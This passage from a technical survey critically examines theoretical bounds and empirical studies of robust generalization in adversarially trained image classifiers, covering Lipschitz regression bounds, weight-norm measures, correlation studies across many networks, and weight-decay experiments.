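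More and colleagues study regression with squared error, labels and predictions between −1 and 1, and ℓ2 attacks of radius ε. Their class contains all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, so L here describes the model and not the loss. Let ν be the average variance of the label given the input. No model can have a risk below ν, with or without an attack. If a model's clean training error is e, then

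robust generalization gap ≥ ν − (√e + Lε)²

An attack changes the model's output by at most Lε, so it increases each absolute training error by at most Lε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average squared training error under attack is then at most (√e + Lε)². Since the robust risk is at least ν, it exceeds the robust training error by at least ν − (√e + Lε)².

For ν = 0.25, e = 0.05, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.145. Reversing the uniform bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

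Rad(robust losses) ≥ ½·( ν − (√e + Lε)² − 4·√( log(1/δ)/(2n) ) )

which is about 0.06 for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01. The losses here run from 0 to 4.

This lower bound on the gap weakens as the attack gets stronger, falling from 0.2 at ε = 0 to 0 at ε ≈ 0.28. It measures how much of the ordinary overfitting remains under attack, so it cannot explain why gaps are larger with an attack than without one.

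More and colleagues also prove an upper bound, showing that the complexity of the robust losses is at most twice that of the clean losses for every ε. This holds because the largest and smallest outputs of a model within distance ε of x are both L-Lipschitz functions of x, and the robust squared error is the larger of their two squared errors. The Lipschitz class already contains the functions that an attack produces, whereas the linear class does not.

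Combining the two bounds turns them into a condition on L. More and colleagues conclude that L must still be at least of order n^(1/d) when they use the complexity of the whole class. They then restrict the class to models whose mean squared robust loss is at most r. For d ≥ 3 and inputs from a connected region of diameter D, the complexity of this smaller class is at most a constant, which depends on d, times

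(1 + LD)·n^(−1/d) + √(r/n)

They find that the resulting lower limit on L depends on the attack radius and on √(r/n), and present this as a change in the order of the law.

The change seems to come from the argument rather than the models. A model that meets the conditions at radius ε also meets them at radius 0, because its clean loss never exceeds its robust loss. Setting ε = 0 in the same inequality then gives the order n^(1/d) again, a stronger requirement on L than the one at ε > 0 when n is large. The term √(r/n) does not matter, because r is at most 16 and the term is therefore at most 4/√n, which is never of larger order than n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3.

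In this form, the law is weak for images: with 60,000 examples and 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is about 1.01. More and colleagues note that the number of parameters does not appear in their results and would enter only through an additional assumption such as isoperimetry. They report no experiments and leave the cross-entropy loss used in classification to future work.

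## Weight norms in adversarially trained networks

The upper bounds for deep networks, except the versions that cap the loss, grow in proportion to the product of the layers' norms, and so does the lower bound on the complexity of margins. If this product matters in practice, networks with larger products should have larger robust generalization gaps. Xiao and colleagues trained 88 networks and found that adversarial training raises both the norms and the gap. Experiments by other groups show a much weaker link between the norms and the gap.

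### The 88-model study

Xiao and colleagues trained VGG networks with 11, 13, 16 or 19 layers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. VGGs are plain stacks of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Training ran for 200 epochs with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The attack was PGD in the ℓ∞ norm with radius 8/255 and step size 2/255, using 20 steps in training and 40 in testing.

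For each trained network they computed

(product of the layers' Frobenius norms) / γ

where γ is the 5th percentile of the margins on the training set, so 95% of the training examples have a larger margin. For adversarially trained networks, they measured the margins on attacked images. Three layers with norms 2, 3 and 4 and a γ of 0.5 would give 48. The theorem requires the norm limits and γ to be fixed before training, whereas here they come from the trained network. This is a minor problem, because applying the theorem to a grid of possible values in advance costs only a small extra term.

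The measure was larger after adversarial training than after standard training for the VGG networks on both datasets. The product of (1, ∞)-norms, computed for VGG-16 and VGG-19, showed the same pattern with even larger values. Margins were smaller after adversarial training at the 1st, 3rd and 5th percentiles, so the result does not depend on the choice of percentile. Xiao and colleagues describe the contribution of the margins as modest, which implies that the norms account for most of the difference.

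The CIFAR-100 results are weaker evidence. VGG-16 and VGG-19 reached only 19% and 21% robust test accuracy there, compared with 63% and 62% clean accuracy after standard training. According to the paper, 50,000 images are too few to train these networks well on 100 classes, which makes trends in the norms hard to analyse.

The main example is VGG-19 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Test images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
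|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Adversarial | clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |
| Standard | attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gap of 0 in the last row gives no information about generalization, because the standard network misclassifies every attacked training image and so cannot do worse on new ones. Its margins on attacked training images are all negative or zero, so the training term of the margin bound is 1 for every positive γ. A gap is informative only if the network fits its training data, as it does in the other three rows.

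### Do the gaps scale with the bounds?

Xiao and colleagues explain the other three gaps by splitting the bounds into two factors. The first, C, depends on the sample size, the architecture, the size of the inputs and the attack radius. The second, W, is the norm measure above. They then treat each gap as proportional to a product of the two:

- standard training, clean images: C_std · W_std
- adversarial training, clean images: C_std · W_adv
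- adversarial training, attacked images: C_adv · W_adv

C_std comes from the peeling bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir for networks without an attack, and C_adv comes from the covering-number bound for deep networks. Since C_adv is larger than C_std and W_adv is larger than W_std, the three products rank in the same order as the three gaps. The paper concludes that part of the robust gap is unavoidable and that better training might reduce the rest by keeping the norms small.

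The argument treats upper bounds as estimates. A larger upper bound does not imply a larger gap, and the sizes of the two factors do not match the measurements. For the adversarially trained VGG-19, the gap on attacked images is 2.2 times the gap on clean images. The ratio of the fixed factors is

C_adv / C_std = (1 + ε/B) · h · √(log l)

where B is the size of the inputs and h is the largest layer width, counting the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates and VGG-19 has 19 layers, so the ratio is more than 5,000. Counting each weight of a convolutional kernel only once lowers it to about 1,800.

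Almost all of this ratio comes from the width term h, which may be an artefact of the proof. The attack radius contributes only the factor 1 + ε/B, which is 1.03 for pixel values up to 1. Using the same covering bound for clean and attacked images would therefore predict gaps that differ by 3%, while using the peeling bound for the clean images instead predicts a difference of several thousandfold. The measured ratio of 2.2 fits neither prediction.

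The comparison also uses the same W_adv for clean and attacked images. The network's margins are larger on clean images, so the correct W for the clean gap is smaller. Some of the difference attributed to C may therefore come from the margins.

From standard to adversarial training, the clean gap grows by a factor of 2.5, and the norm measure grows by a factor of at least 3.2 in the weight-decay experiments below. This looks like a better match, but the measure multiplies many layers, so small changes in each layer compound. Over 19 layers, a factor of 3.2 corresponds to norms only 6% larger per layer, and norms 20% larger per layer would give a factor of 32. The gap cannot keep growing in proportion to such a product, because it cannot exceed 100 points.

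### The size of the bounds on real networks

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds for their VGG networks exceed 10⁹ on CIFAR-10, and they call tighter norm-based bounds an open problem, with or without attacks. The figure they refer to plots the norms, so 10⁹ seems to leave out the other factors in the theorem. For VGG-19, which has about 20 million weights, these are

| Factor | Value |
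|---|---|
| Constant for several classes | 48 |
| √d, for an ℓ∞ attack and Frobenius norms | 55 |
| B + ε | 1.03 |
| √(P·log(3l)/n), with P the number of weights | 40 |

Together they multiply the norm measure by about 110,000, so a measure of 10⁹ gives a bound of about 10¹⁴ on a quantity that cannot exceed 1/2. The bound would be even larger if the 10⁹ were computed from the norms of the kernels instead of the layers' full matrices.

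Capping the loss at 1 and using a single cover of the weights, as for the small network in the covering-number section, reduces the bound by a factor of about 10¹², to about 80, which is still vacuous. Tripling the norm measure raises this tighter bound only from 80 to 81, so the bound gives almost no reason to expect a larger gap from a network with larger norms.

### A test on 1,344 networks

The 88 networks mostly differ in architecture, dataset and training method, and every adversarially trained network differs from its standard counterpart in more than its norms. A broader sample helps to separate these influences. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with an attack radius of 8/255. They varied eight settings:

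- the architecture (ResNet18 and two wider residual networks)
- the training method (standard training, ordinary adversarial training, and two variants of it called TRADES and MART)
- the number of attack steps, the optimizer and the batch size
- data augmentation, extra training data and early stopping

They measured robust accuracy with 10 steps of PGD and obtained gaps from 0 to 70 points.

They compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and the correlation is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. A value of 0.18 means that about 59% of pairs agree, compared with 50% by chance.

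The table gives the correlations for all the networks, then the average correlations within groups that share an architecture and within groups whose average losses on attacked training images differ by at most 0.1.

| Measure | All networks | Same architecture | Similar training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
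| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Average margin on attacked training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Inverse of the 10th-percentile margin, attacked images | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Size of the loss gradient at clean inputs | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.35 |

The product of Frobenius norms rises with the gap, as Xiao and colleagues found, but the relation is weak unless the architecture is fixed. Wider and deeper networks have much larger products whatever their gap. The comparison closest to the VGG study changes only the training method and keeps the other seven settings the same. The correlation then averages 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.39 across settings, so the direction of the VGG result holds on average but not in every setting.

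The products of weight norms also vary too widely to be proportional to the generalization gaps. Kim and colleagues report that the logarithm of the product ranges from roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet18 alone. Even if this is the logarithm of squared norms, the product itself varies by a factor of more than 10¹⁰ across networks whose gaps all lie between 0 and 70 points.

The product of spectral norms is essentially unrelated to the generalization gap, with an overall correlation of −0.13. This product is the main part of spectral complexity, and *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* suggests that a larger spectral complexity relative to the margin likely explains why robust gaps exceed standard ones. The paper also names smaller robust margins as a cause, but the evidence on margins is mixed.

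Contrary to the theory, networks with larger average margins on attacked training images tend to have larger gaps, and the correlation is strong. Kim and colleagues compute this margin from the predicted probabilities. The 10th-percentile margin, which is closer to the one in the VGG study, agrees with the theory, since networks with smaller margins by this measure tend to have larger gaps. Both correlations nearly vanish among networks with similar training loss.

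This pattern suggests that much of the relation comes from how well each network fits the attacked training data. A network that barely fits its attacked training images has small margins and a small gap, because its training error is high. A network that fits them perfectly has larger margins, and all of its robust test error counts towards the gap. Comparing networks within groups of similar training loss removes most of this effect. The product of Frobenius norms then has a correlation of 0.11, which means that about 55 or 56 in 100 pairs agree. That figure may be somewhat too low, because the groups still mix architectures.

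Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 published models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. The product of Frobenius norms had a correlation with the robust generalization gap of only 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.17 on CIFAR-100. The finding that networks with smaller input gradients had larger gaps, even at similar training loss, conflicts more directly with the reasoning behind the norm bounds. Those bounds limit how much the output can change with the input, so less sensitive networks should have smaller gaps.

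### Networks that fit random labels

A norm measure can rank networks in the wrong order even when their generalization gaps differ greatly. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares networks trained adversarially on true labels with networks trained adversarially on random labels. A network that fits random labels has learned nothing that carries over to new images, so its gap is as large as possible. Yet the product of spectral norms and the ℓ1 norm of the weights, both divided by the margin, could be lower for the networks trained on random labels.

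Standard training has the same problem. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) studied more than 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, and found that many norm-based measures were negatively correlated with the generalization gap, particularly when the optimizer added randomness to training. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) still calls finding a reliable measure of robust generalization a challenge.

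None of this contradicts the theorems. Under them, a class with small norms has a small worst-case generalization gap, but a network with large norms can still generalize well. Because the bounds exceed 10⁹, they are also consistent with any ordering of the gaps among real networks.

### Changing the norms with weight decay

Correlations cannot establish that large norms cause large generalization gaps, because something else may raise both. Xiao and colleagues suspect that networks with small norms cannot fit attacked training images, so adversarial training has to end at weights with large norms, but they say that testing this would take much larger experiments. If they are right, the need to fit the attacked images raises the norms and could also widen the gap in other ways.

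Changing the norms on purpose is a better test. Weight decay does this by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. Xiao and colleagues found that adversarially training VGG-16 and VGG-19 with weight decay gave smaller norm products and smaller robust gaps than training without it. They then raised the weight decay in steps.

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | best robust test accuracy; the default in the study |
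| 1 × 10⁻³ | training error close to zero, large gap |
| 3 × 10⁻³ to 7 × 10⁻³ | smallest gaps, rising training error |
| 6 × 10⁻³ and above | negative 5th-percentile margin |
| 9 × 10⁻³ | 90% error on both training and test images |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so the last network has learned nothing and has no gap. The main text of the paper puts this failure at 10⁻² instead. Robust accuracy is best at a decay well below the range that gives the smallest gaps. Stronger decay narrows the gap largely by making the network worse on its training images, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the norms from that of a poorer fit. The ℓ1-penalty experiments of Yin and colleagues have the same ambiguity.

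Weight decay reduced the norm measure, but its smallest value in this series, 6.01 × 10¹² at a decay of 4 × 10⁻³, was still above the 1.90 × 10¹² of standard training. The paper states that the norms fall steadily as the decay rises. This is consistent with a minimum at 4 × 10⁻³ only if the measure is divided by the margin, because the ratio then rises again once the margin shrinks faster than the norms.

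Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, reached much smaller norms without losing accuracy. They first tried 17 fixed values of weight decay on a 28-layer wide residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Small values led to robust overfitting, and large values prevented the network from fitting the attacked training images, as in the VGG study.

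Their alternative sets the decay coefficient at every step to a constant times ‖gradient‖/‖weights‖, so the pull towards zero always has the same strength relative to the gradient of the classification loss. They tested the final networks with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is usually stronger than PGD alone.

| Dataset | Weight norm, fixed → adaptive | Robust test accuracy, fixed → adaptive |
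|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6 → 7.1 | 45.2% → 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.3 → 13.4 | 22.5% → 27.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 102.1 → 5.4 | 44.2% → 47.1% |
| Flowers | 19.9 → 13.9 | 32.4% → 39.2% |

Adaptive decay also reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, extending training from 50 to 300 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 3.5 points with fixed decay, but by only 0.7 points with adaptive decay. The benefit of adaptive decay grew with attack strength, from 0.5 points at a radius of 2/255 to 4.9 points at 8/255.

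Ghiasi and colleagues report test accuracy but not the generalization gap, though their training losses give some indication of its size. They list the classification loss on attacked training images plus the fixed weight-decay penalty. Subtracting the penalty leaves a classification loss on CIFAR-100 of about 0.01 with fixed decay and 1.5 with adaptive decay. The adaptive-decay network, which has smaller norms, fits its training images far less well, so its gap must be much smaller. Only about 5 points of that reduction come from better accuracy on new images.

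On CIFAR-10 the two training losses are only about 0.02 and 0.06, so both networks fit nearly all attacked training images. The generalization gap therefore shrinks by roughly the 5 points gained on the test set, while the total weight norm falls by a factor of 5. If every layer's norm shrank by the same factor, the product of the norms over 28 layers fell by a factor of more than 10¹⁹.

One reason for this mismatch is batch normalization, a standard part of such residual networks that rescales the values inside the network to a fixed average and spread. In a layer followed by batch normalization, dividing all the weights by 5 leaves the network's output unchanged, so a smaller norm doesn't make the trained function simpler. It can still affect training, because a gradient step of the same size changes smaller weights by a larger proportion. This effect may explain the gain in robust accuracy.

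Larger reductions in the weight norm also did not always come with larger gains in robust accuracy. On the house numbers, the norm fell by a factor of 19 and robust accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while on the flowers the norm fell by a factor of 1.4 and robust accuracy rose by 6.9 points.
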